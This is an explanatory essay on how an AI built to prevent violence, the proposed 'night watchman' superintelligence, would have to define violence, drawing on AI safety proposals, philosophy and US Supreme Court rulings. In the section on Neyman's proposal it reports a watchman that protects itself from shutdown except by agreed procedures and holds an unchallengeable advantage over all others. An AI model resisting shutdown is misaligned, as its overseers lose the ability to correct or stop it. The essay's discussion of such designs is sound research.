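# What Counts as Violence for an AI Tasked with Preventing It

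## What would a violence-preventing superintelligence be asked to do?

A violence-preventing superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system whose only job is to stop people from using violence on each other. A superintelligence (often called ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is an AI that far outperforms humans at practically every intellectual task, including strategy and engineering. Nobody has built one, but writers on AI safety have outlined one that prevents violence several times since 2001, and most of them call it a night watchman.

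The name comes from political philosophy. Robert Nozick, an American libertarian philosopher, popularised the idea of a night-watchman state, a government whose only functions are to protect people against assault and theft, enforce their contracts and defend them from outside attack. To do this, it must also keep a monopoly on violence, which means breaking up any militia strong enough to get in its way. These functions cover more than violence in the everyday sense, since someone can steal or default on a debt without touching anyone. The AI proposals that use the name differ considerably in how many of these functions they include.

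### Five proposals

An early version appears in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design study for an AI that reliably benefits people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety as a field, took his setting from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where most people live as software inside "polises", small self-governing computers that each hold trillions of minds. Egan's polises are at peace, but Yudkowsky doubted they would stay that way. If every new AI ran its own polis by its own rules, one would eventually turn out to be an aggressor and absorb everybody not already protected by another superintelligence. Perfect defences would make things worse in a different way, because the ruler of a sealed polis could torture its inhabitants forever and nobody outside could stop it.

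Yudkowsky's answer was the Sysop (short for system operator), a single AI that acts as the operating system for the Solar System and later for all of human space. It would stop anyone from coercing or abusing another sentient being, even if the victim were an AI that a hobbyist had built on his home computer to torment. Otherwise it would not interfere. In Yudkowsky's example, a man who hates interference can do whatever he likes with the matter he owns, but if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at your house, he gets an "illegal operation" error.

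All this assumes that someone has already built a Friendly AI (today usually called "aligned"), meaning one whose goals are good for humans and stay that way as it grows more capable. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out from its moral foundations and the facts whether a Sysop was a good idea, rather than have programmers install the Sysop rule. He would lose his reason for wanting a Sysop if someone showed that neither the aggressor problem nor the torture problem was real.

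In 2001 Yudkowsky saw no good reason why a Friendly AI should not race to superintelligence at maximum speed, because he believed that power corrupts only humans. In recent years he has publicly called for a halt to frontier AI development. A commenter on a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, says he thinks the top priority after such a pause is to make adult humans more intelligent. This is hearsay, though it fits his call for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that illustrates what a halt might look like as policy. Governments would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people know how to build it safely. On that view, a night watchman would be built much later, if ever.

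David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad and later ran a UK government-funded safety programme, had brought the phrase "night watchman" into the discussion by 2022. The post *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, which he endorsed, collects his statements. He wanted a single dominant AI that would guarantee its citizens, humans and possibly AIs, a baseline of security and nothing more. Everyone could then have their own AI, because the watchman would prevent them from going to war.

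Davidad used boundaries to define "security". A boundary is the line around a person or group that others may not cross without consent, such as a person's skin. In a later dialogue, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he agreed that he mainly means the boundaries around humans, to some degree those around animals and plants, and maybe those around nations and institutions. The hope is that a programmer can find these boundaries in a model of the world without first writing down all of human ethics. One candidate tool is the Markov blanket, a concept from statistics. It is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once you know the state of the blanket, the outside gives you no further information about the inside. Davidad credits the mathematics of boundaries to the researcher Andrew Critch.

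His proposed goal for the machine is short enough to write out. Give each citizen *i* two scores. The first, *bᵢ*, is zero if nobody has violated the citizen's boundaries and negative if somebody has. The second, *rᵢ*, is zero if the citizen has baseline access to natural resources and negative if not. The machine then tries to maximise

*U* = the minimum, over all citizens *i*, of *bᵢ* and *rᵢ*.

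The best possible value is zero, so making contented people happier does not raise *U*. Because *U* is a minimum and not a sum, a benefit to a million people cannot offset an injury to one. But if one citizen is at −5 and the machine cannot help him, sparing another citizen an injury worth −2 does not raise *U* either, so a working version of the formula would need some repair.

This mandate does not match the ordinary meaning of violence. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* summarizes davidad's plan as protecting people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer. A tumour grows inside a person's boundary, and a machine that treated it uninvited would itself violate that boundary. A virus comes from outside, so it counts whether or not anyone released it. The mandate also covers people who have no water, through *rᵢ*, even if nobody has attacked them. Davidad also agreed that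 the machine would need a separate list for things like clean air, which no personal boundary contains.

He assumed less than Yudkowsky did, because the machine would need to understand only a small set of conditions that, if met, make human survival very likely, not everything people value. He hypothesized that such a set exists and that someone can write it down, but left the question open. He also acknowledged that if the watchman's safeguards ever failed, humanity would not recover.

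*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) gives the fullest statement of duties. Eric Neyman, an alignment researcher, developed the idea independently of davidad and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who had discussed nearly the same one. He imagines the United States and China racing towards superintelligence, with the transition from human-run affairs to ASI taking a year or two. A small group could release an engineered virus if powerful AI is widely available, and if it is concentrated, the losing side might start a nuclear war before its rival gets too far ahead. The night-watchman ASI would be central to a treaty ending the race.

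The first duty of Neyman's watchman is to prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. It leaves one-off murders and other small crimes to nation-states, which can deal with them by conventional means. Neyman also gives it duties beyond peacekeeping. It prevents or audits any rival ASI, protects itself from shutdown except by procedures agreed in advance, and blocks countries from claiming large parts of space before humanity has had time to think. It guards against AI-enforced dictatorship and other arrangements that nobody could later undo. It also polices negotiations, so the United States could not threaten to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries signed a deal. Neyman would regretfully accept exceptions to what the watchman prevents, such as one for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, if Beijing would not sign without it.

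Several commenters thought the later duties undermined the first. One called them poison pills and pointed out that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they rely on leverage. That seems right, at least about the bargaining clause. The Muhammad example involves no bomb or soldier, so a machine that has to stop it needs a theory of fair dealing as well as a theory of violence. Neyman takes alignment as given, since people in his scenario have "basically figured out" how to train AIs they can trust.

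In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended that the US and China agree to what Axios' *First look* described as a "verified slowdown", with superintelligence arriving in 2040. Its six authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2040* discusses a nightwatchman ASI only in a supplement on space governance, which suggests that every probe sent to settle another star might carry one to prevent the colony from seizing resources that belong to others. The scenario also has rules against slavery and torture, but otherwise leaves settlers a great deal of freedom.

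The slow timetable is supposed to give society years of work with roughly human-level AIs before anything stronger exists, so that it has time to solve both alignment and the problem of definitions. The supplement concedes that advanced ASI may need to reflect for some time on exactly where torture and slavery begin. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter asked why anyone should expect the AIs to be good at philosophy by then. One of its authors replied that this might be very difficult, would not happen by default, and deserved more careful treatment than they had given it.

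A month later, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) turned the passing suggestion into a proposal. On Earth, states mostly punish wrongdoers after the fact. That cannot work between galaxies, because news of a conquest may take millions of years to arrive. So each settled star system needs its own watchman, able to stop a violation before it happens. The watchman enforces a universal code with three rules: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical amounts of suffering. The second rule covers threats such as "vacuum decay", a bubble of destruction expanding at the speed of light, which some physical theories allow and a sufficiently advanced civilisation might be able to set off. The watchman might also enforce contracts on request and perhaps collect taxes. Otherwise, settlers govern themselves as they wish.

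Forethought asks for "100% reliability" from the watchman, which a footnote relaxes to an expected number of failures far below one across all civilisations and the whole future. If a billion galaxies each had a million settled systems, there would be 10¹⁵ watchmen, and each one's chance of failing over its whole working life would have to be well under one in 10¹⁵. The authors say they would probably oppose building the watchman if nobody can guarantee that it will enforce only the narrow code.

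### Why the wording matters more than in a criminal code

A criminal code with a clumsy definition of assault does limited damage. The police cannot be everywhere, prosecutors drop silly cases, juries acquit, appeal courts narrow the wording, and parliament eventually amends it. People who think the law is unjust hide from it or resist it, sometimes successfully. Much of what the statute forbids therefore continues largely undisturbed, and the definition doesn't have to be exactly right at the start.

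The watchman's designers want to remove most of this slack because a watchman that a determined army could defeat would not keep the peace. Neyman expects the task to be fairly easy because the machine will be by far the most capable AI in the world and will keep it that way. Forethought wants it "unchallengeable", with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower everyone else combined. Such a machine could handle every case its instructions cover. It can stop every shove on Earth if they count a shove as violence, but it won't stop poisoners if they leave out poisoning.

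Mistakes in either direction could also last. Forethought notes that no government in history has had the power to keep a legal code unchanged indefinitely, and worries that a code too broad and too hard to change would prevent moral and social progress. If the code is too narrow or too easy to change, rogue actors will get around its wording or rewrite it.

Preventing violence would also change how states use pressure short of violence. One commenter on Neyman's proposal observed that war is currently the last resort in world politics, and that the possibility of war affects every negotiation. If war were forbidden, something else would become the last resort, and what replaced it would depend on how the drafters defined violence. A definition that covered military attacks but not sanctions would benefit a state with strong banks and a weak army.

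Neyman would let the major powers amend or retire the watchman by consensus, suggests a court-like procedure for unclear cases, and considers splitting the machine into one system that decides what to do and another that checks whether the decision is within bounds. Each of these limits works only if the machine reads and follows its instructions, so they do not replace the constraints that a budget or an angry crowd places on a police officer.

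Letting a superintelligence work out the definition of violence for itself may well be the right way to handle odd cases, but it helps less with the central ones. Yudkowsky held that nobody should have to tell a Friendly AI explicitly what to do in every situation, and AI 2040 leaves hard concepts to AIs that have had time to reflect. But governments are unlikely to sign a treaty if the machine will define its key term after they have given up the means to object. One commenter on Neyman's post also doubted that the machine would interpret the term neutrally, because training an AI to be a good watchman would probably give it a lot of other values too. Another commenter argued that the watchman must fail because nobody can capture international politics in simple rules without loopholes. The same argument would imply that ordinary law must fail, but ordinary law gets by with loose words and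 loopholes, helped by all the slack just described.

### The four parts of a mandate

The superintelligence's mandate is what its makers authorise it to prevent and on what terms. It has four parts: what triggers action, whom the superintelligence watches, how early it acts, and what it has to judge. A definition of violence settles the first part directly and affects the other three, often in ways its author did not intend.

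Suppose two neighbours have quarrelled for years about a fence. One evening one of them picks up a kitchen knife, walks next door and stabs the other in the chest.

The *trigger* is the kind of event that makes the machine act. Practically everyone agrees that a stabbing is violence, but the proposals treat it differently. The Sysop would presumably block the knife as it blocks the laser. For davidad's machine, the blade crosses a boundary and pulls the victim's score below zero. Neyman's watchman would leave the stabbing to the local police, and Forethought's code has no entry for murder. A trigger therefore needs to specify a scale as well as a type of act, because preventing all violence is a very different task from preventing only violence that could kill thousands.

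What the AI must prevent also determines whom it must watch. Tanks massing on a border are easy to see. Neyman thinks spotting bioterrorists is a little trickier but ultimately not that hard, and Forethought hopes its watchmen can monitor only large-scale industrial technology, without following individuals around. None of this monitoring would catch a man with a kitchen knife. Every household has kitchen knives, so an AI that must prevent every stabbing has to be able to see into every kitchen. One reason to leave preventing murder to states is that it avoids this surveillance.

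A narrow trigger can still come with broad surveillance. A commenter on Neyman's post argued that we restrict police searches because the police enforce so many different laws. By this argument, an investigator who enforced a single ban, say on self-replicating weapons, and could leak nothing about anything else might justifiably search far more widely, and an AI could meet that condition because its operators can wipe its memory afterwards. Another commenter replied that people would have no reason to believe the promise that nothing would leak, and that even an honest search power sets a precedent that later governments will be tempted to use. Both points seem sound. How much surveillance is justified therefore depends partly on whether outsiders can verify what the AI does with the information it collects.

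Someone would have to choose *how early* the machine acts. Police usually arrive after the victim has been hurt. The machine could step in when the attacker swings his arm, when he leaves his house with the knife, when he buys it, or when he first tells a friend that he would like to kill his neighbour. Acting earlier saves more victims but also catches more people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one knife purchase in a million leads to a stabbing, and that the machine identifies 99% of future attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million buyers, it would flag about 10,000 harmless people for one attacker. A superintelligence might do much better than 1%, but predicting an attack at the time of purchase would still be harder than recognising one in progress, because the buyer may not yet know what he is going to do.

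Finally, the machine would have to *judge* questions that no sensor can answer, such as whether an injury was deliberate and whether the victim agreed to it. Davidad's example in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* is a surgeon who cuts into a patient to remove a tumour. An overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgeon, because physically a blade is going through skin. The patient's consent makes the difference, but the present mathematics of boundaries doesn't represent consent; davidad hoped that Critch would find a way to include it. A commenter on the same dialogue added questions that consent does not resolve, such as when a fetus acquires a boundary of its own, or how much alcohol one may serve a guest before it becomes a violation. Somebody would have to choose a convention for the machine to follow in these cases.

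In the fence quarrel, the machine has to make this kind of judgement as soon as the victim fights back. Suppose he catches the attacker's wrist and breaks it. The machine now sees two people injuring each other by force, and it needs a rule to tell defence from attack. In 2023 davidad suggested that perhaps the machine should only ever defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. Under that rule, it would have to find a way to stop the attacker's knife without hurting him.

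## Is violence only physical force that injures?

Every definition of violence covers a man who attacks his neighbour with a kitchen knife. Suppose he instead puts a little arsenic in the neighbour's tea every day for three months, lures him into a cellar and locks the door, or watches him choke without helping. He doesn't strike the neighbour in any of these cases. Whether an AI tasked with preventing violence should intervene depends on whether its definition of violence includes them.

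In *Two Concepts of Violence* (2005), a review of the literature, the political philosopher Vittorio Bufacchi points out that philosophers tend to define violence in one of two ways. Some define it as an intentional act of excessive or destructive force, which he calls the minimalist conception, and others as a violation of somebody's rights, which he calls the comprehensive conception. A government that strikes a minority off the electoral roll violates their rights without using force on anyone, so it commits violence only on the comprehensive conception.

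Davidad's machine leans towards the view of violence as violation, because it looks for boundaries crossed without consent, however gently. But a machine that had to prevent every violation of rights would need a list of rights, and people have fought wars over which rights belong on it. In the encyclopedia entry *Violence*, Coady (1998) objects that wide definitions include too much and load the word with too much condemnation. The narrow conception looks more promising for a night watchman, if only because a camera can detect a punch more easily than a breach of rights.

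### The strict definition

In *The Concept of Violence in International Theory*, Finlay (2017) explains that a strict version of the narrow conception usually defines violence as the intentional infliction of severe harm by people on other people. The harm is normally bodily injury or physical damage, though some writers add psychological harm. The attacker directs it at the victim's body or at something the victim values, such as a house. Acts of violence are also typically sudden, forceful and sensational.

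How sudden and forceful an act looks is separate from whether one person intentionally harms another, and one often occurs without the other. A thunderstorm is violent, and the British philosopher John Harris remarked that one can stir a cup of tea violently, but neither is an act of violence.

Several words in the strict definition would greatly affect what a machine counts as violence. "Severe" excludes an ordinary shove, "other people" excludes suicide, and "human agents", taken literally, excludes an attack that an AI carries out on its own initiative. Neyman's watchman has a separate duty to deal with rival AIs, but a treaty that relied on the strict definition alone would have a large gap.

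The political theorist Christopher Finlay argues that calling an act "violence" creates only a presumption that it was wrong, which a good enough reason can overcome. "Murder" is different because the word already implies that the killing was wrong, so nobody can murder justly. A man who breaks his attacker's wrist may therefore be both violent and in the right.

### The World Health Organization's definition

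The best-known official definition of violence covers much more than physical force that injures. It appears in *Violence*, the opening chapter of the World Health Organization's *World report on violence and health* (2002). More than 160 experts contributed to the report, which was the first comprehensive review of violence as a global health problem. The WHO wanted researchers to be able to use the definition for measurement, and each clause reflects a separate choice about what counts as violence.

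Violence must be an "intentional use" of something, which means the person must intend the act but need not intend its result. In the WHO's example, a parent vigorously shakes a crying baby to quieten it and causes brain damage. This counts as violence because the parent meant to shake the baby, even though they did not mean to injure it. Most road crashes and burns do not count, because nobody intended the act that caused them. The strict definition would probably exclude the parent's act, since it requires an intention to harm.

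The WHO's definition of violence requires the use of "physical force or power". The WHO added "power" to include threats and intimidation, as well as neglect and other omissions. A parent who never feeds a child commits violence under this definition, even without using physical force. The force or power may be "threatened or actual", so a threat can be violence before anyone carries it out.

The target may be oneself, another person, or a group or community. Of the roughly 1.66 million violent deaths that the WHO estimated for 2000, 815,000 were suicides, 520,000 were homicides and 310,000 were deaths in war. Nearly half the deaths that a machine with this mandate had to prevent would therefore have been self-inflicted. Yudkowsky's Sysop, which only protects people from one another, would presumably have ignored the suicides.

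The act must result in harm or have "a high likelihood" of doing so, so shooting at someone and missing still counts. Someone must also decide how high the likelihood has to be. Although a researcher can leave this vague, a machine needs a specific threshold.

Finally, the harm may be injury, death, psychological harm, maldevelopment (a child failing to develop normally, for instance) or deprivation. The WHO includes all of these because much abuse of women, children and old people does lasting damage without injuring or killing anyone. An act can count as violence even if it is legal or local custom approves of it, so a man who hits his wife commits violence even if he and his neighbours think it normal.

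This definition is sensible for epidemiologists. If they count a doubtful case of neglect, the worst result is a slightly inflated total. But it would be alarming as an instruction to an AI that can overpower every army on Earth. Read literally, it covers an employer who dismisses a worker, because the employer intentionally uses power against another person and deprivation may well be the likely result. No public health official would read it that way, but officials rely on a good deal of common sense that isn't in the text.

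### Poison, locks and hunger

The strict definition has the opposite problem of excluding too much, and slow poisoning is the best example. Putting arsenic in someone's tea involves no sudden movement or visible force, and the victim may die quietly in bed, yet it is as clear a case of one person killing another as a stabbing. Harris collected similar examples, which Finlay retells, such as sliding a stiletto slowly between someone's ribs. In another, children in Belfast during the Troubles strung cheese wire between two lampposts to injure soldiers riding past in vehicles. Because the children could do this at their leisure, Harris said it was not a violent act but was clearly an act of violence.

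One reply is to accept that a strict definition of violence excludes slow poisoning, as the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, one of the ablest defenders of such a definition, concedes. A philosopher can accept this because he can still call poisoning murder and condemn it just as strongly. But a night watchman AI that acts only on violence has no other category under which to stop a poisoning, so its designers would have to drop the requirement that violence be sudden and forceful.

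Locking someone in tests a different part of the definition, the requirement of injury. Suppose the neighbour in the cellar has a bed, food, water and a lamp. He followed his host downstairs willingly and the door locks electronically, so no one has touched him. If the host stood in the doorway and pushed him back each time he tried to leave, we would readily call it violence. The lock has the same effect without the pushing. Yet the strict definition hardly applies until the captivity begins to damage the prisoner's health or mind. The WHO's definition covers it from the start, as a use of power that deprives him of his freedom.

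Starving a dependant can involve no physical force at all. Suppose a mother who wants her baby dead leaves it in its cot and doesn't feed it. She doesn't hit the baby or lock it in, and in one sense she does nothing at all. If a kidnapper let a prisoner starve in a cellar, nobody would doubt that he had killed the prisoner, and the baby is no more able to leave its cot than the prisoner is to leave the cellar. It seems wrong for a machine to rescue the prisoner and ignore the baby. But if the machine counts a failure to feed as violence, it needs a reason not to count other failures to help as violence too.

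Harris argued that there is no such reason. His argument, as Finlay reports it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Poisoning, the cheese wire and the stiletto are acts of violence.
2. None of them looks violent, so violence does not have to be sudden, loud or dramatic.
3. They belong with shootings and stabbings because they have the same moral character: someone is responsible for serious harm to another person.
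4. A person can also be responsible for harm that he failed to prevent, without having actively or directly caused it.
5. So failing to prevent comparable harm, such as the early deaths of people in desperate need, is violence too.

Harris called these failures "negative acts", and the result "non-violent violence". His category is still narrower than structural violence, which needs no responsible person. But by his definition, many people who have never hurt anyone in the ordinary sense are violent, including almost anyone who could afford to save a starving stranger and doesn't.

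The argument is weakest at its third step, because two acts can be equally bad without being the same kind of act. A fraudster who empties a pensioner's savings may do something much worse than a man who slaps his brother, but only the slap is violent. Finlay quotes the political theorist Norman Geras's remark that "there are other evils in the world than violence". One can condemn people who ignore a famine as harshly as Harris does without calling what they do violence. Harris's examples prove that poisoning resembles shooting in some important respect, but that respect could be how the harm comes about rather than how blameworthy the act is.

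The poisoner's victim would have lived if the poisoner had never existed, whereas the famine victim would have died anyway. People often use this difference to reject the fourth step. But the same test groups the starving baby with the famine victim, because the baby would also starve if its mother vanished and no one else took over. Anyone who wants to count the baby's case as violence but not the famine needs a different distinction, such as the mother's special duty to her child or her wish for it to die.

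### Intending harm and closing off escape

Finlay proposes what he calls the double-intent account to explain what poisoning and shooting have in common. On this account, an act is violence if the agent intends both to inflict destructive harm on a target and to use a technique that will eliminate or get round the target's means of escaping or defending against that harm.

A fast punch lands harder and leaves the other person less time to duck. Finlay calls this time the "response window". A knife shortens the window much as a fist does but causes more damage, and a gun works from so far away that the victim may not know anyone is there. A hidden bomb leaves no time at all. Speed and noise are common in violence because they are good ways of beating someone's defences. Finlay can therefore explain why the strict definition seemed plausible without making speed or noise essential to violence.

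Secrecy works just as well at denying the victim time to respond. The Belfast children chose wire because the soldiers would not see it until too late. Secret poison is even more effective because the victim is already dying when he learns that something is wrong. Finlay says that the response window is then measured in "negative units". An attacker can push the stiletto in slowly only if he has already drugged or subdued his victim, or has found someone who could not resist to begin with. Assaulting someone paralysed by illness is violence, however calmly the attacker does it.

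Burglars also strike when nobody is home to stop them, so the account needs a way to exclude theft. It does this by requiring that the harm be "destructive". A thief who hacks into your bank account and takes £1,000 gains exactly what you lose, which Finlay calls appropriative harm. A murderer does not gain the life he takes. The greater the mismatch between the victim's loss and the attacker's gain, the more destructive the harm. Someone who drugs you and steals a kidney gains the kidney, but not the health and bodily integrity you also lose. Finlay admits that the line is blurry. If a rich man steals a poor man's last £1,000 and leaves him to go hungry, the poor man loses more than the rich man gains, even though the sum is the same, so the robbery may be partly an act of violence.

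He considers slavery a borderline case but counts it as violence because an owner, although he gets the slave's labour, cannot literally acquire the slave's freedom. The same reasoning covers the locked cellar. The host does not gain the freedom that his prisoner loses, and a lock is a very clear example of a technique for preventing escape. The account therefore covers a case that the strict definition misses, without appealing to a general list of rights.

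Some of the definition's other additions are less desirable in an AI guard. Finlay includes mental harm when the attacker bypasses the victim's defences, as interrogators do with sensory deprivation, and he accepts that sustained verbal abuse can qualify. He also considers a slanderer who tells a head teacher that the school janitor is rumoured to have downloaded child pornography, knowing that the man will lose his job. The janitor cannot answer an accusation made behind his back, and the slanderer gains nothing comparable to what the janitor loses. Finlay accepts that this has all the characteristics of violence, though perhaps of a "soft" kind. A man who forges evidence to get his enemy sentenced to death is also violent, but one who gathers honest evidence for the same purpose is not, because a trial gives the accused a chance to defend himself. An AI using this definition would therefore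 have to monitor what people say about each other and check whether testimony is true.

The account's exclusions may matter more. One is recklessness. In 2011, Libyan rebels in Tripoli celebrated by firing into the air, and the falling bullets caused casualties. Finlay thinks this was callous but, like drunk driving, not violent, because the gunmen did not intend to harm anyone. He also excludes harm that someone foresees but does not intend. Bufacchi's test case is a group of Fenians, Irish revolutionaries who dynamited a prison wall in the 1860s to free two comrades and killed people living nearby. Bufacchi counts the killings as violence because the deaths were foreseeable and therefore avoidable. Finlay answers that blowing up the wall was violent and killed the neighbours, but was not violence against them. He compares the Fenians to rescuers who blast open a cave to save trapped explorers,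 knowing that the explosion will destroy a nearby house. Few people would say the rescuers had committed violence against the owner.

This seems right as a matter of English, but it doesn't help the people living near the prison. Finlay's hypothetical drought shows the practical difficulty more clearly. One state diverts a river to improve its farming, and many people downstream die, which its leaders foresaw but did not want. Finlay says this is not strictly violence, although it may be close enough to justify the downstream state in using force if nothing else works. An AI that used his definition and had no task except preventing violence would allow the diversion, then stop the downstream state's army from reopening the river.

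Consent also makes some cases hard to classify. If two people agree to take turns punching each other because each enjoys hurting someone, Finlay still counts it as violence, since each uses the bargain to lower the other's guard. If both want to be hurt, he is less sure. He thinks even suicide can be seen as violence, citing Wittgenstein's remark that a suicide has to rush his own defences. So the most sophisticated of the narrow definitions may, like the WHO's, include the 815,000 suicides.

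Finlay says that negligence and failures to assist are not violence, but he counts attacks on people who are already helpless, and he is willing to count a siege that starves its victims. His account should therefore cover a mother who withholds food in order to kill her baby, since she has chosen a method the baby cannot defend against. It should not cover a mother who drinks and forgets to feed her baby. The babies are equally hungry, and the cases differ only in what the mothers intend.

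A protector still has good reason to care about the second intention. People can often protect themselves when a danger is open or slow enough to avoid. A violent attacker tries to stop them from doing so, which is when they most need someone else to step in.

### Two cases in the US Supreme Court

Judges have considered the same examples, because American federal law attaches serious consequences to crimes that involve "the use of physical force". One statute bars people convicted of a "misdemeanor crime of domestic violence" from owning a gun, and it defines such crimes partly by that phrase. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this definition in *United States v. Castleman* (2014). Castleman had pleaded guilty in Tennessee to intentionally or knowingly causing bodily injury to the mother of his child. A lower court thought this did not prove he had used physical force, because a person can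 injure someone without it, for example by tricking her into drinking poison.

The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that physical force is force exerted through concrete bodies, as opposed to intellectual or emotional force, and that a person can apply it indirectly. Castleman had argued that nobody would describe sprinkling poison into a drink as using force. The Court replied that the use of force is employing the poison to do harm, not the sprinkling itself. Otherwise, pulling a trigger would not count as using force either, because the bullet causes the injury. Since all bodily injury requires force in this sense, anyone who knowingly causes such an injury has used force.

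If whatever injures a body counts as force, the definition correctly includes poisoning. But "force" then adds nothing to "injury", and the definition becomes one of knowingly hurting people. It still doesn't cover the prisoner in the comfortable cellar.

The ruling also left open whether injuring someone by doing nothing involves physical force, a question the U.S. Supreme Court reached in *Delligatti v. United States* (2025). Salvatore Delligatti, an associate of a New York Mafia family, had agreed to arrange a killing and given a street gang a loaded revolver to carry it out, but the police arrested the gang on the way. He received five extra years for using or carrying a gun in connection with a "crime of violence", which the law defines as a felony that has the use, attempted use or threatened use of physical force as an element. Under the Court's method, judges ignore what the defendant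 did and ask whether the offence always involves force. Delligatti argued that murder does not, because New York's murder law covers a parent who deliberately starves a child, and that attempted murder was therefore not a crime of violence.

He lost by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that parents who refuse to feed their child cause his death as surely as if they had poisoned him, because he would not have died but for their choice. He argued that people can "use" things by deliberately doing nothing. A car owner uses the rain to wash his car by leaving it in the street, and a fugitive uses the darkness by lying still. A mother uses bleach if she finds her child drinking it and lets him go on because she wants him dead. Thomas added that murder is the standard example of a violent crime, that the common law had long recognised murder by omission, and that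 it would be very odd for a definition of "crime of violence" to leave out murder.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, began his dissent with a lifeguard who recognises a drowning swimmer as his enemy and stays in his chair. Gorsuch agreed that the lifeguard is a bad man and probably a criminal, but denied that he uses physical force. He cited a search of a large database of American English that found 47 non-specialist examples of the phrase "use of physical force", all of which referred to physical contact. According to a 1981 Senate report he also cited, a dam operator who endangered people living upstream by refusing to open the floodgates would not be committing a crime of violence under the same wording.

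Gorsuch's reading of the phrase seems more convincing. The rain example shows that "use" can be passive, but few people would say that the owner used physical force on his car. Thomas is more persuasive about the law's purpose, since it would be strange to treat murder as non-violent because a few murderers starve their victims. The two justices are partly answering different questions, Gorsuch what "physical force" means and Thomas which crimes are violent. Writing "force" into a watchman's mandate because it sounds objective will probably lead to the same disagreement.

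The dissent also raises a worry that would be more serious for a machine than for a court. At common law, people can be guilty of failing to act only if they had a clear legal duty to act, as a father has to his child or a doctor to his patient. Gorsuch complained that the majority's rule drops this condition, because it treats anyone who knowingly causes injury by failing to act as using force. In practice, other law limits the rule's effect. The extra sentence applies only to someone who has committed a felony, and New York does not convict people of murder by omission unless they had a duty to the victim. A machine whose only instruction was the majority's rule would have no murder statute to supply the missing duty.

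### Minds, accidents and rescues

Suppose a man serves peanut curry to a colleague with a severe allergy. He may have forgotten about the allergy, or he may be trying to kill her, and the scene would look the same either way. A machine that prevents only intentional harm has to determine which it is before she eats, and for that it would probably need his messages, his searches and some history of how the two get on. Requiring intent therefore reduces the number of acts the machine may stop, but it can increase the amount of information the machine needs about everybody. Under Finlay's account, the machine would need even more, because it would also have to work out why the man chose curry.

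Attackers could also exploit the requirement of intent. A poisoner can send poison through a courier who thinks he is delivering chocolates. The courier intends no harm, so the AI has to trace the parcel back to the poisoner to find the intent.

Criminal courts care about intent mainly because they have to decide whom to blame and how much to punish. A machine whose only task is to keep the colleague alive could take the plate away, or tell her what is in it, without judging what the cook intended. Intent matters more when these milder measures aren't enough and the machine is considering whether to restrain someone. It could reasonably be allowed to warn people about any serious danger but use force only against deliberate attacks, though warning about every serious danger is a wider job than preventing violence.

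Relaxing the intent requirement slightly would include reckless acts, which American law treats inconsistently. In *Voisine v. United States* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a reckless domestic assault is enough to trigger the gun ban from Castleman's case. On the dissenting view, using something means employing it for a further purpose, which requires intent. Five years later, in *Borden v. United States*, five justices held that a sentencing law with very similar wording requires at least knowing conduct. Celebratory gunfire could therefore count as a use of force under the gun ban but not under the sentencing law.

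If the definition drops intent altogether, the AI would have to prevent every serious accident, including car crashes, kitchen fires and falls from ladders. The surest way to do that is to stop people driving, cooking and climbing, and few governments would agree to it. Yet the case for dropping intent is strong for the largest harms. A virus that escapes from a careless laboratory can kill as many people as one that a terrorist releases, and davidad's plan already covers both. A drafter could sensibly require intent for harm to a few people and ignore it where millions might die, though the resulting rule would no longer be a definition of violence.

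Counting omissions as violence would change the mandate more than anything else in this section. Everyone can obey a ban on attacks at the same time by doing nothing, but a duty to rescue requires action and has no obvious stopping point while some people are in danger and others could help them. A machine that enforced Harris's definition would have to order bystanders to rescue drowning people and take money from people who had failed to give it to the starving. A superintelligence could presumably prevent a very large share of all deaths, and on Harris's view each of those deaths that it knowingly allowed would be its own act of violence. davidad wanted the machine to leave cancer alone, but under this definition it could not, and it would end up running the world's hospitals and farms.

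The common law counts an omission only when the person had a duty to act. This rule covers a parent who lets a baby starve but not a stranger who fails to relieve a distant famine. To apply it, the AI would need to know what duties people have to each other, and countries disagree about that. The AI could instead count an omission only when someone wants the victim harmed and controls the victim's access to food, help or escape. That would cover the parent, as well as a kidnapper who neglects a captive, and would exclude the stranger without requiring a full theory of duties. A lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown is a harder case. He didn't put the swimmer in the water, but other bathers may not have attempted a rescue because they saw he was on duty.

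## Does a threat count as violence?

Suppose the man with the kitchen knife never stabs anyone. Instead, he shows his neighbour the blade and threatens to stab him unless he moves the fence back a metre by Sunday. The neighbour moves it. Neither man is hurt, but the neighbour has lost a strip of garden because he was afraid of dying.

The WHO's definition covers this threat because it includes force that is "threatened or actual". The strict definition requires severe harm, and the threat caused none unless fear counts. Finlay's double-intent account fits even less well, because his typical attacker tries to leave the victim no time to respond, while a man who wants a fence moved by Sunday has to give his victim time to move it.

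### Displays of weapons and the moment before the first shot

Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist and one of the founders of peace research, treated threats as violence in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969). He distinguished violence that works on the body from violence that works on the soul, and put threats in the second group, along with lies and brainwashing.

Galtung thought a wordless threat, such as a nation testing nuclear weapons or a group throwing stones around without hitting anybody, might itself be a type of psychological violence because it "constrains human action". He added that this constraint is intended, and that the balance of power doctrine relies on it.

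Galtung also described "latent" violence, which has not happened but could easily come about. His example is racial conflict so tense that a small challenge would set off a great deal of killing. He wanted a way to say that violence is already present in the day, the hour and even the second before the first shot. He compared this to an unstable equilibrium, like a ball balanced on top of a hill.

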